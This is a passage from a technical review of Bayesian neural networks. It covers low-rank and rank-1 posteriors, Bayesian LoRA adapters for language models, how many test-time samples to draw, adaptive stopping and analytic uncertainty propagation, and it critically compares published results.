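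A **generalisation bound** is a guarantee, computed from the training data, that the error on new data will not exceed some value. It is vacuous if that value is larger than the largest possible error. Toure and Stephens first derive a PAC-Bayes bound, whose penalty depends on how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Using fewer random parameters multiplies the penalty by about √(ρ(m + d)/(md)), which is 0.24 for the 512 × 512 layer at rank 15. For the trained recurrent network, this bound is vacuous above a rank of about 11, and the experiments used ranks 14 and 20. The full-rank version is always vacuous. A second bound, based on Gaussian complexity, falls from 45.6 at full rank to 19.0 at low rank, but both values are vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bounds support the idea that a lower rank limits overfitting, but they give no useful guarantee for the networks in the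 experiments.

### Adapters and the Laplace approximation

A large pretrained language model already has good weights, and retraining all of them for each new task takes too much memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains only a low-rank change to it:

W = W₀ + BA

where B is m × ρ and A is ρ × d. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and ρ = 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of what W₀ holds. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

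Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, argue that Bayesian methods are better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining. Pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples tends to make them overconfident. A posterior over the adapters also covers about six million parameters instead of seven billion.

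Their method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves fine-tuning unchanged and adds the uncertainty afterwards. It applies the Laplace approximation to the trained adapter weights, using the inverse of the loss's curvature as the covariance. With six million weights, the curvature matrix would have 36 trillion entries. A standard approximation replaces each layer's part of it with a product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For A, one of these is 8 × 8 but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix, so Yang and colleagues compress the larger one to a low rank.

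To make predictions, they treat the model's scores as a linear function of the adapter weights. The scores for an input are then Gaussian, so drawing more samples requires no extra forward passes, although computing their covariance requires gradients for each input. The Laplace approximation also estimates the marginal likelihood p(D), which they use to set the width of the prior without a separate validation set.

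### BLoB, step by step

In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) object that Laplace-LoRA can only estimate uncertainty around the weights that fine-tuning produced. BLoB learns the means and spread of the adapter weights together during fine-tuning. Only A is random, because noise on B would disturb the pretrained model from the first step. Noise on A initially has no effect because B starts at zero.

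1. Freeze W₀, set B to zero and give the entries of A random means μ and small standard deviations σ.
2. Take a batch of examples and draw one ρ × d matrix E of Gaussian noise.
3. For each example, draw two vectors of random signs, s with d entries and t with ρ entries.
4. Compute the layer's output for an input h as W₀h + B(μh + [(E ∘ σ)(h ∘ s)] ∘ t).
5. Add the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers to a reweighted KL divergence between the posterior of A and a Gaussian prior centred on zero.
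6. Update B, μ and σ by backpropagation, and return to step 2.
7. To predict, draw A several times, run the model with each draw and average the probabilities.

Steps 3 and 4 apply Flipout to the small matrix A. The program stores g, where σ = g², instead of storing σ directly. Wang and colleagues found this necessary for σ to grow quickly from its small starting values.

The resulting posterior over the full matrix is Gaussian around W₀ + Bμ. Two weights in the same column have covariance Σₖ bᵢₖbₗₖσₖⱼ². Weights in different columns are independent, so the noise from different inputs partly cancels in a wide layer, as it does with a mean-field posterior. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL term for A equals a KL term for the full matrix if the prior on the full matrix varies only in the directions set by B. Training changes B and therefore changes this implied prior, but strict Bayesian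 inference requires a fixed prior.

### What BLoB achieved on a language model

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight language model Llama2-7B for 5,000 steps on each of six question-answering tasks. They put adapters on the output layer and on two matrices in every attention layer. They used the same settings for all methods and tasks, except on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Laplace-LoRA failed with those settings and got its own. The tasks also included Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two words completes a sentence.

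| Method | Winogrande-small accuracy | ECE | NLL | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 69.0% | 0.298 | 3.17 | 69.1% | 0.290 | 2.85 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.5% | 0.280 | 2.79 | 68.7% | 0.275 | 2.67 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 69.6% | 0.285 | 2.71 | 66.2% | 0.292 | 2.46 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.2% | 0.042 | 0.60 | 66.8% | 0.163 | 1.03 |
| BLoB, mean of A only | 70.9% | 0.206 | 0.91 | 70.8% | 0.206 | 1.19 |
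| BLoB, 5 draws | 66.3% | 0.109 | 0.68 | 67.3% | 0.112 | 0.90 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 69.1% | 0.094 | 0.63 | 68.8% | 0.096 | 0.78 |

The ordinary adapters were badly overfitted. Giving both Winogrande answers a probability of one half would give an NLL of 0.693, far better than their 3.17 and only slightly worse than BLoB's 0.63. Almost any regularisation looks good compared with adapters this overfitted. The comparison includes no adapter with temperature scaling or early stopping, either of which might have removed much of the overconfidence.

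Most of the improvement in NLL also needs no sampling at test time. Using only the mean of A gives 89% of BLoB's gain over ordinary LoRA on Winogrande and 80% on ARC-Challenge. Training with noise apparently leads to better weights, which is consistent with the noise acting as a regulariser. Averaging over draws matters more for calibration, accounting for just over half of the gain on both tasks, but it lowers accuracy by about two points.

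Laplace-LoRA was better than BLoB on Winogrande-small but less reliable across tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, its ECE was 0.333, compared with 0.131 for ordinary LoRA and 0.036 for BLoB. A plain mean-field posterior on A was also unreliable. Its accuracy on Winogrande-small averaged 56.5%, with a spread of nearly eight points between runs, so the details of BLoB's parameterisation and sampling seem to matter. On BoolQ, the largest training set, ordinary LoRA was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.032, and BLoB lowered it to 0.014.

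Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and tested them on harder subjects. In college chemistry, BLoB had the lowest ECE, at 0.098, compared with 0.108 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.217 for ordinary LoRA. In college physics, its ECE was 0.183, worse than Laplace-LoRA's 0.139 and the ensemble's 0.175. Its NLL in physics was 1.46, slightly worse than the 1.39 from giving four answers equal probability. The ensemble's figures may be unreliable, because its OpenBookQA scores and those of an adapter trained with weight decay are swapped between the paper's two results tables. All these tasks involve choosing among a few fixed answers, and Wang and colleagues leave free-text generation to future work.

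### Successors in 2026

Later methods mostly try to reduce computation or put the randomness where it is more useful. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat the adapter as a sparse Gaussian process, a model that summarises a distribution over functions with a small set of variables. Ordinary LoRA is the limit of this model as the uncertainty goes to zero. On models with 7 to 30 billion weights, they report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL, with 0.42 million extra parameters and 1.2 times the training resources. BLoB reduces ECE by 69% and NLL by 80% on Winogrande-small, which suggests how large such percentages can be when the baseline is overfitted.

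In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) let the noise on the adapter depend on the input. They report that this improves both accuracy and calibration and narrows the gap to full fine-tuning. When they predicted an electronic property of porous crystals, the model's uncertainty tracked its errors more closely than the uncertainty from a trained ensemble of adapters did.

The product BA is a sum of ρ outer products, some of which may be unnecessary. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns a distribution over which terms are active, so each adapter has ρ uncertain on/off variables instead of thousands of uncertain entries. This worked better than applying ordinary dropout to the same terms. Because Bayesian LoRA still requires substantial resources, *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* compresses the trained parameters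 further.

### Perturb-and-Correct

All the methods so far restrict the noise. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) instead allows large random perturbations and then cancels their effect on familiar inputs. It needs only a trained network and some of its training inputs, called the calibration set.

1. Choose a hidden layer and draw a small set of random directions in the space of its weights.
2. For each ensemble member, add a random combination of these directions to the layer.
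3. Run the calibration inputs through the perturbed layer.
4. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs on these inputs match those of the original network as closely as possible. A penalty keeps the new weights near the old ones.
5. Leave all other layers unchanged and average the members' predictions.

Step 4 uses no labels and no gradient descent. To perturb several layers, one repeats the procedure from the first layer to the last, correcting after each perturbation.

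A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. The unit computes max(0, x), and the next layer multiplies the result by 2. Adding 0.5 to the unit's input changes its value to h = max(0, x + 0.5). On the calibration inputs 1, 2 and 3, this raises the unit's value by 0.5, and refitting the next layer to 2h − 1 restores the original outputs. At x = −1, the original network outputs 0, but the refitted one outputs −1. At x = 10, both output 20.

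Quint derives an exact formula for this remaining difference. Let Δ(x) be the change in the hidden layer's values at input x, Θ the original weights of the next layer and xᵢ the calibration inputs. After the correction, the next layer's output differs from the original by

Θ [Δ(x) − Σᵢ αᵢ(x) Δ(xᵢ)]

where the numbers αᵢ(x) come from the least-squares fit. The members disagree at x to the extent that the changes on calibration inputs fail to predict the change at x. In the example, all the calibration inputs change by 0.5 and so does x = 10, which leaves no difference. Distance from the data is therefore not enough to produce disagreement, and Quint accepts that some unfamiliar inputs will not raise the uncertainty. The opening problem of ReLU networks that grow certain far from their data can survive this method when every member stays in the same linear region.

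The correction addresses the weakness that Izmailov and colleagues found in random subspaces, whose predictions hardly became more uncertain away from the data. Quint's perturbations can be much larger without spoiling the fit. In a simulated robot task, they substantially changed the hidden values on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but changed the outputs mainly on unfamiliar ones. Quint's method balanced accuracy on familiar data and NLL on unfamiliar data better than a subspace method, a Laplace approximation or SWAG. Quint also applied it to an image transformer with 86.6 million weights.

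Each member stores its own version of the corrected layer, which takes 262,656 numbers for a 512 × 512 layer with biases. This is far more than a rank-1 component needs for the same layer, but each member stores nothing extra for the rest of the network. Prediction still requires a pass per member, though the layers before the perturbation need to run only once. The ensemble has no direct interpretation as a posterior, because it has no prior or likelihood and the size of the perturbations is tuned.

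### When a rank above 1 is worth its cost

Dusenberry and colleagues support their choice of rank 1 partly with the k-tied results, which they summarise as showing that a rank of 1 to 3 captures most of the variational posterior's variance. Those results describe the matrix of standard deviations in a mean-field posterior, which has no correlations between weights. They show how far such a posterior can be compressed, but give no evidence about how many correlated directions a good posterior needs. Dusenberry and colleagues measured diminishing returns in the number of components, not in the rank.

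The direct evidence on rank is mixed. Compressing the standard deviations of a trained network works better at rank 2 than at rank 1, but rank 3 adds almost nothing. With low-rank covariances, ResNet-18 was still improving at rank 4, while AlexNet sometimes got worse as rank increased. In LoMETab's tabular ensembles, rank made a difference only when the members were initialized far enough apart. These results are inconsistent with a universal limit at rank 3 or 5.

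Ranks are also not comparable between methods. In W = ABᵀ, the rank limits the mean as well as the noise, so too low a rank makes the network inaccurate even if its uncertainty estimates are good. This is why Toure and Stephens need ranks of 14 to 20, while rank 2 is enough for the k-tied normal. The rank of an adapter, such as 8, limits only the change to a pretrained matrix that already works.

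The price of one more rank differs even more. The table gives it for a 512 × 512 layer.

| Method | Extra stored numbers | Extra multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative mask with Gaussian factors | 2,048 | About 263,000 per example |
| k-tied normal | 1,024 | 262,144 per batch |
| Low-rank covariance | 262,144 | About 262,000 per example |
| W = ABᵀ | 2,048 | 1,024 per example |
| Adapter with random A | 1,536 | 1,024 per example, for a given draw of A |

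With adapters and ABᵀ, a higher rank adds so little overhead that one can increase it until accuracy on held-out data stops improving, then check that calibration hasn't worsened. For the k-tied normal, rank 2 is a sensible default. Raising the rank of a low-rank covariance is harder to justify, because each extra rank takes as much memory as another copy of the layer, and that memory could go toward a separately trained network, which would reach a different region of good weights. With multiplicative noise, a second rank is worthwhile only if it improves predictions more than a second draw or a second component would, because all three require another product with W.

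## How many samples to draw at test time

A rank-1 BNN with K components and M samples from each averages the outputs of K × M forward passes for every prediction. One can change M after training without changing the weights. More samples bring the computed average closer to the exact average over the variational posterior, but each additional sample takes the same amount of computation and improves the average less.

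### Why few draws raise the loss

Let p be the probability of the correct class after exact averaging over the variational posterior, and let v be the variance of this probability from one draw to the next. The average of N independent draws, p̂, has mean p and variance v/N, so it is right on average. Its loss is too high on average, because −log p̂ rises faster below p than it falls above it. If p is 0.6, an estimate of 0.4 adds 0.405 to the loss, while an estimate of 0.8 removes only 0.288. This is Jensen's inequality again, and a Taylor expansion around p gives the size of the effect:

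−log p̂ ≈ −log p − (p̂ − p)/p + (p̂ − p)²/(2p²)

The middle term averages to zero and the last one to v/(2Np²), so

E[−log p̂] ≈ −log p + v/(2Np²)

With p = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, v is 0.04 and the excess loss is 0.04/(0.72N).

| Draws N | Typical error of p̂ | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The excess loss shrinks as 1/N, but the typical error in the predicted probabilities shrinks only as 1/√N. The NLL of a whole test set can therefore look stable while the probabilities for a single input still change noticeably from run to run.

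The formula fails when the spread is large compared with p. Suppose half the draws give the correct class a probability of 0.001 and the other half give it 0.199, so p is 0.1. With one draw, the formula predicts an excess loss of 0.49, but the true excess is 1.96.

Averaging only a few draws also makes a classifier too confident. In the earlier example, two models give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If both are equally likely, the exact average is (0.5, 0.5), but a single draw always has a confidence of 0.9. When the exact average is underconfident, the extra confidence can improve calibration, so ECE may not fall steadily as M grows.

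Estimates of epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, are too low on average when there are few draws. A single draw gives an estimate of zero because there is no other prediction to compare it with. In the same example, the expected estimate is 0.184 with two draws and 0.281 with four, while the exact value is 0.368. An OOD detector that relies on disagreement between draws may therefore need more of them than class prediction does.

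### What changes with fixed components

A prediction from a mixture uses every component equally, so only the noise within components causes sampling error. If v_w is the average variance within a component, then

excess loss ≈ v_w / (2KMp²)

Suppose four components assign average probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to the correct class, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between draws from the same component. One draw from each component gives an excess loss of 0.0035. Picking a component at random for each of the four draws would raise the excess to 0.012, because the differences between components would add to the noise. In BatchEnsemble, v_w is zero, so further passes repeat the same four predictions.

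For fixed K, the NLL should therefore follow a + b/M, where a is the loss of the exact average over the K components. Raising M cannot reduce a, but training a new model with more components can.

### The rank-1 ablation on CIFAR-10

Dusenberry and colleagues trained their four-component Gaussian rank-1 network with one draw per component, then varied M without retraining it.

| | M = 1 | M = 4 | M = 25 |
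|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| NLL, clean images | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy, clean images | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| ECE, clean images | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| NLL, corrupted images | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 76.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| ECE, corrupted images | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.070 |

Drawing 96 extra passes helps more on corrupted images than on clean ones. On corrupted images it lowers the NLL by 0.07 and adds about one point of accuracy, while on clean images it lowers the NLL by only 0.003 and leaves accuracy unchanged.

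Fitting a + b/M to the first two columns for clean images gives b = (4/3)(0.128 − 0.126) = 0.0027 and a = 0.1253. The fit predicts an NLL of 0.1254 at M = 25, which matches the measured 0.125. This is a weak test, because the NLL changes by only three units in the last printed digit overall. We can also use b to estimate roughly how large the learned noise is. Setting b equal to v_w/(2Kp²) implies that, within a component, the probability of the correct class typically varies by about 15% of its mean, with a range of 10% to 18% due to rounding. The components have therefore not shrunk to points, which could have happened in training.

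On corrupted images, b is 0.053 and a is 0.787, so a + b/M predicts 0.79 at M = 25, but the measured value is 0.77. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because even the most favourable unrounded values predict 0.781, and the measured value must be below 0.775. A mixture of easy and hard images cannot explain it either, because adding curves of the form a + b/M gives another curve of that form.

A more likely cause is that the approximation fails on images where most draws are wrong and a few are right. Suppose 2% of draws give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.01. The expected loss is then 4.36 with 4 draws, 4.06 with 16 and 3.69 with 100, whereas fitting the approximation to the first two losses gives 3.98 for 100 draws. Small samples usually contain no good draw, so much of the improvement requires many draws. Dusenberry and colleagues don't report the probabilities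 from individual draws, which would show whether this happened. In any case, a curve that looks flat between M = 1 and M = 4 on clean data is weak evidence about how much more samples would help on shifted data.

### Why the Cauchy version used four samples

For Gaussian factors on image data, Dusenberry and colleagues used one sample per component in their main results. For Cauchy factors they used four and gave no reason. They probably did so because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails. A single extreme factor can ruin a draw, and averaging reduces the damage. Suppose a component normally gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, but one draw in ten is ruined and gives it 0.01. The expected loss is 0.555 with one draw and 0.227 with four, close to the limit of 0.209 as the number of draws grows. A few draws therefore remove most of the excess loss when bad draws are rare, but not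 when good draws are rare.

With four components, even M = 1 averages four draws. Going to M = 4 would help most if ruined draws were common, which they may well be, since every layer draws hundreds or thousands of factors. Dusenberry and colleagues list no Cauchy result for M = 1, so the size of the gain is unknown. Comparing their Cauchy result at a larger M with the Gaussian result at M = 1 would give the Cauchy network an unfair advantage.

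The average of the predicted probabilities converges even with Cauchy factors, which have no mean or variance, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and so have finite variance. Logits are unbounded, so with Cauchy factors their average may never converge, however many samples one draws.

On the hospital records, where both versions used 25 samples, earlier work that also had Dusenberry as its first author had used 200.

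### How quickly other posteriors level off

Other posteriors can need many more draws than the Gaussian rank-1 network. The table gives the total number of networks averaged for each prediction.

| Posterior | Data | Networks averaged | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1, four components | CIFAR-10 | 4, 16, 100 | 0.128, 0.126, 0.125 |
| Mean-field | CIFAR-10 | 1, 5 | 0.353, 0.271 |
| Three mean-field members | CIFAR-10 | 3, 15 | 0.265, 0.254 |
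| Markov chain Monte Carlo | ImageNet | 1, 30 | 1.08, 0.883 |
| BLoB adapters | ARC-Challenge | 5, 10 | 0.90, 0.78 |

The second and third rows come from *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (Jantre, Madireddy and colleagues, 2022), which used ResNet-32. Drawing five samples instead of one raised the accuracy of a single mean-field network from 91.9% to 93.2%. The paper's main comparison uses one draw from each Bayesian model, which makes the single network look much worse than it is.

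Their ensemble comes from one long training run. After the mean-field network converges, they save it, shift its means by three standard deviations, and train it again to get the next member. Extra draws helped this ensemble much less than they helped the single network, partly because three members already divide the sampling error by three. But if each member had the same spread as the single network, the NLL should still have fallen by about 0.027, and it fell by 0.011. The members may be less noisy. Each new member starts with standard deviations of one millionth and trains for only 100 epochs at low learning rates, so its spread has little chance to grow.

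The ImageNet figures come from Heek and Kalchbrenner, and Dusenberry and colleagues quote them for comparison. Accuracy rose from 74.2% with one sample to 77.5% with 30. Each sample is a complete stored ResNet-50, so averaging all 30 requires storing 768 million parameters, whereas further draws from a rank-1 posterior need no extra storage.

In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) found that raising the number of draws from 10 to 100 improved both validation accuracy and log-likelihood for a ResNet-18 with a mean-field posterior on ImageNet. They trained this posterior with VOGN, an optimiser similar to Adam that also learns a variance for every weight. They expect more draws to help only up to a limit.

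Osawa and colleagues also varied the number of draws during training, which can be chosen separately from the number at test time. With two draws instead of one on each of 128 processors, training converged in fewer epochs and to a better result, but each epoch took about 1.5 times as long. A third draw gave no significant further improvement. On CIFAR-10, with smaller batches and fewer processors, training needed several draws per processor to remain stable.

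The results for the language-model adapters in the last row had probably not levelled off either. Fitting a + b/M to the two values gives a limit of about 0.66, well below the 0.78 reached with ten draws. This limit is a rough guess, because the fit uses only two points and the predictions are very noisy.

These numbers fit the formula, in which the number of draws needed depends on how much predictions vary within a component. In the rank-1 network, predictions vary little on clean images, and the four components reduce the remaining error. The numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks and data differ.

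### Errors that more draws cannot fix

Drawing more samples brings the prediction closer to the average over q, which may itself be far from the true posterior predictive. Suppose the correct probabilities for two classes are 0.6 and 0.4, but the exact average over q gives 0.9 and 0.1. The expected log loss is then 0.984, compared with 0.673 for the correct probabilities, and this gap remains even with infinitely many draws from q.

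In the ablation, the rank-1 network's ECE with 100 forward passes was 0.070 on corrupted images and 0.007 on clean ones. Increasing the number of passes from 4 to 100 lowered the ECE on corrupted images by only 0.010, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the model and its posterior. The mean-field posterior in Wilson and Izmailov's regression problem had a similar error that more samples did not fix.

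Even an accurate sampling method can have this problem. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run that Sharma and colleagues examined, each chain produced stable predictions, but the three chains often disagreed on corrupted images. Anyone who looked at only one chain would have seen a flat curve and might have concluded that the posterior average was accurate.

A flat curve can also mean that the posterior is very narrow, either because the data leave little uncertainty or because training has collapsed the spread. The check for collapse described earlier helps tell these cases apart.

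### Choosing M

The best number of samples M depends on the metric and the inputs, so one has to measure it on validation data. A single set of stored predictions is enough for all the measurements.

1. Choose the metric that matters for the application, such as NLL, ECE or the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs.
2. Prepare a clean validation set and one with the kind of shift the model is likely to meet.
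3. Draw about 100 samples from each component and save the class probabilities from every draw.
4. For M = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, split the saved draws into separate groups of M per component. Average the probabilities in each group over all its draws and components, then compute the metric.
5. Plot the average of the metric over the groups against M, along with its spread.
6. Repeat with networks trained from other random seeds.
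7. Choose the smallest M beyond which the remaining improvement is too small to matter on both data sets.

Plotting the NLL against 1/M makes the last step easier. Where the approximation holds, the points lie on a straight line, and extending it to 1/M = 0 estimates the loss with unlimited samples. If the line bends downwards near zero, this suggests rare good draws, as on the corrupted images, and larger values of M are needed. The variation between training runs can serve as the tolerance. If the NLL varies by 0.005 between seeds, 96 extra passes are hard to justify for a gain of 0.003.

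Saved predictions take up little space for small problems. For 10,000 images, ten classes, four components and 100 draws per component, the probabilities take up 160 megabytes at four bytes per number. With a thousand classes, one can save just the probability of the correct class if the metric is NLL.

Step 4 averages probabilities rather than logits (the scores before the softmax) because the posterior predictive is defined as an average of probabilities over the posterior. Averaging logits computes a different quantity, and more draws do not correct this. For example, suppose two draws give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.3. The average probability is 0.645, but averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives 0.867, because the very confident draw has an extreme logit that dominates the average.

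An appendix by Dusenberry and colleagues sets out the two calculations and recommends a numerically stable form of the correct one. If ℓₙ is the log-probability that draw n gives to the correct class, the loss is

−log Σₙ exp(ℓₙ) + log N

Standard libraries compute the first term with a log-sum-exp function, which subtracts the largest ℓₙ before taking exponentials so that very small probabilities don't round to zero.

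Dusenberry and colleagues draw new rank-1 factors for each test example. Using one draw for the whole test set gives the same expected NLL, but the measured value varies more between runs, just as sharing draws across examples makes training gradients noisier.

### Stopping when the answer is settled

Drawing a fixed number of samples, M, takes as much computation for an obvious image as for an ambiguous one. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, instead keep drawing samples for each input until they settle the decision.

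One could compute an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every draw and stop once the leading class is clearly ahead. But such an interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Checking it again and again gives it many chances to be wrong, and the rule would stop at exactly those moments. Denoodt and Hess therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of regions C₁, C₂ and so on that satisfies

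P(μ lies in C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α

where μ is the vector of exact average probabilities over the variational posterior. With α = 0.05, the chance that any region in the whole series misses μ is at most 5%, so one may stop at any time.

Their regions come from a betting argument. For each candidate value of a class's average probability, a hypothetical gambler bets against that value as the draws arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler is unlikely ever to multiply the starting capital many times over, so the method rules out any value for which this happens. The remaining values form an interval with lower bound L and upper bound U. Because μ doesn't change, each new interval can be intersected with all the earlier ones. The class probabilities must also sum to one, which tightens the intervals further.

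To choose a class, the procedure is:

1. Draw a network from the posterior and compute its class probabilities.
2. Update L and U for every class.
3. Stop if the lower bound of the leading class is above the upper bounds of all the others.
4. If the number of draws reaches a cap, return the leading class and mark it as unresolved.

The guarantee holds if the intervals contain μ, because the leader's true average is then at least its lower bound, which is above every other class's upper bound and so above every other true average. Denoodt and Hess prove similar guarantees for two other rules. One stops when every class probability is known to within a chosen error, and the other stops when it is clear whether any class reaches a given threshold.

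They tested the rule for choosing a class on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, using a ResNet-18 with a Laplace approximation that treated all the weights as independent. The reference answer for each image was the leading class after 1,000 separate draws. The rule could use at most 200 draws. Because computing the bounds takes time, they were checked at only eight points, the first after 16 draws.

| Method | Average draws | Agreement with reference | Seconds per image |
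|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 |
| Fixed | 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 |
| Fixed | 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 |
| Adaptive | 48.6 | 99.8% | 0.253 |

The adaptive rule stopped before the cap for 89.9% of the images, and all of those answers matched the reference. It was 2.24 times as fast as using the smallest fixed number of draws that gave the same agreement, including the 0.055 of its 0.253 seconds spent computing the bounds. Half the images needed at most 24 draws. The paper puts the upper quartile at 183, which must be a mistake, because if a quarter of the images needed at least 183 draws and the rest at least 16, the average would be at least 57.

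Lower agreement with the reference does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. The 14 images that account for the difference between 98.4% and 99.8% agreement are probably near ties, where the reference class itself has a good chance of being wrong. If only the predicted label matters, 30 fixed draws may be as accurate as the adaptive rule in half the time. The adaptive rule is more useful when someone needs to know which answers are still uncertain because of sampling. For example, in a simulation with three classes and 500 inputs, about a third of the inputs had two leading classes with average probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44. The rule correctly identified the leading class for all 500 inputs, but with a cap of 400 draws it marked about a fifth of them as unresolved.

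Guaranteeing the accuracy of the probabilities themselves would take more draws. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 between draws, an ordinary 95% interval needs about 60 draws for a margin of error of 0.05, and a confidence sequence needs more. Denoodt and Hess give a stopping rule for this purpose but did not test it.

Their method requires independent draws with the same mean. A rank-1 BNN meets this condition if one takes a single draw from each component, averages the K results and treats the average as one observation. With four components, 16 observations would take 64 forward passes, whereas four passes already gave good results on clean CIFAR-10 images. For rank-1 networks, adaptive stopping therefore looks worthwhile mainly for high-stakes decisions or shifted data, where one would otherwise use a large M for every input.

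### Replacing sampling with one analytic pass

One can also avoid random draws by calculating how uncertainty in the weights spreads through the network. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) does this with a mean and a variance for every unit. In its simplest form, the method treats all weights and units as independent.

1. Start with the input, which has zero variance.
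2. For output h = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ of a linear layer, compute the mean Σⱼ E[wⱼ]E[aⱼ].
3. Compute its variance, Σⱼ { E[aⱼ]² Var(wⱼ) + Var(aⱼ) (E[wⱼ]² + Var(wⱼ)) }.
4. Replace the non-linear function by its tangent at the mean of h. For ReLU, a unit with a positive mean keeps its mean and variance, and a unit with a negative mean gets zero for both.
5. Repeat for every layer, then convert the means and variances of the final scores into class probabilities with a standard approximation.

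Take an input of 2, a first weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, a ReLU, and a second weight with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The hidden unit has mean 2 × 0.5 = 1 and variance 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, and ReLU leaves both unchanged. The final score has mean 1.5 and variance

1 × 0.25 + 0.36 × (2.25 + 0.25) = 1.15

For two classes, the approximate probability is the logistic function of 1.5/√(1 + π × 1.15/8), which is 0.78. Using only the mean weights gives 0.82, so accounting for weight uncertainty makes the prediction less confident, as averaging many draws would.

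Step 4 can lose uncertainty. If a unit has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1 before the ReLU, the method sets both its mean and variance to zero. The true mean after the ReLU is 0.35, and nearly half of all draws would activate the unit. Li and colleagues cite a proof that the tangent gives the best Gaussian approximation for ReLU in total variation, a measure of distance between distributions. That guarantee is of limited help here because just over half of the true distribution is exactly zero, and the approximation matches only that part.

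The amount of computation the pass takes depends on which correlations it tracks. A 512 × 512 layer needs on the order of 512⁴, or 69 billion, operations with a full covariance between all weights, but only about three matrix products if weights and units are treated as independent, one for the means and two for the variances. In transformers, Li and colleagues treat the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, as fixed and pass uncertainty only through the values those weights combine.

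They compared the method with 1,000 draws from a mean-field posterior on four small image data sets. Its NLL was nearly identical on three and slightly worse on the fourth (1.226 compared with 1.182). They then fine-tuned a large image transformer and compared the analytic pass with 50 draws from a mean-field posterior.

| Data set | NLL, 50 draws | NLL, analytic | ECE, 50 draws | ECE, analytic |
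|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.134 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.568 | 0.451 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Satellite images (RESISC) | 0.314 | 0.272 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.135 | 1.080 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Li and colleagues multiply the analytic method's predictive variance by a factor fitted on validation data, but they don't apply a similar correction to the draws. Much of the analytic method's improvement may come from this recalibration, since it would be surprising if an approximation to the average were so much better than the average itself. Sampled predictions could be recalibrated too, so a fair test would fit one extra number for each method.

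The method was less reliable on language tasks. With a Laplace approximation on parts of GPT-2, its NLL was lower than that of sampling on one of three tasks and higher on the other two. In deciding whether two sentences were paraphrases, it was 41.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing, while sampling was 66.5% accurate. Linearising the whole network around its trained weights, as Laplace-LoRA does, reached 72.0% on the same task. Li and colleagues write that their method systematically outperforms sampling in this experiment, but their results contradict this.

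They did not test rank-1 networks. The calculation could be adapted, since an earlier section gave the variance of a rank-1 layer's output for a fixed input, but treating units as independent would be a cruder approximation there. All outputs of a layer share the input factors s, so their errors are correlated and can add up or cancel in the next layer. The calculation would not work for Cauchy factors, which have no variance. A mixture would still need one pass per component, so the number of passes would fall by at most a factor of M. That is almost no reduction for the Gaussian network on clean CIFAR-10 images, where M = 1 already works well.

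## Comparing the methods fairly

A rank-1 network with four components stores about as many numbers as one ordinary network but takes at least four forward passes per prediction, so comparisons favour it when they limit storage but not when they limit computation. The published comparisons differ in what they limit and in how they set up the rank-1 network, and some of their written conclusions don't match their tables.

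### What to hold equal

Stored parameters should include everything needed for a prediction. For SWAG, this means the running averages and the columns of D as well as the average weights.

Comparing networks of different sizes requires converting forward passes into computation, because a pass through a smaller network takes less. Halving the width of a convolutional network leaves about a quarter of its weights and multiplications, so four half-width networks together take about as much computation as one full-width network. Running time may not scale with the number of weights or multiplications. When Toure and Stephens raised the ranks in a transformer with weight matrices of the form W = ABᵀ, its parameter count rose from 0.50 to 3.86 million, but the time for one pass over 872 sentences rose only from 0.214 to 0.239 seconds.

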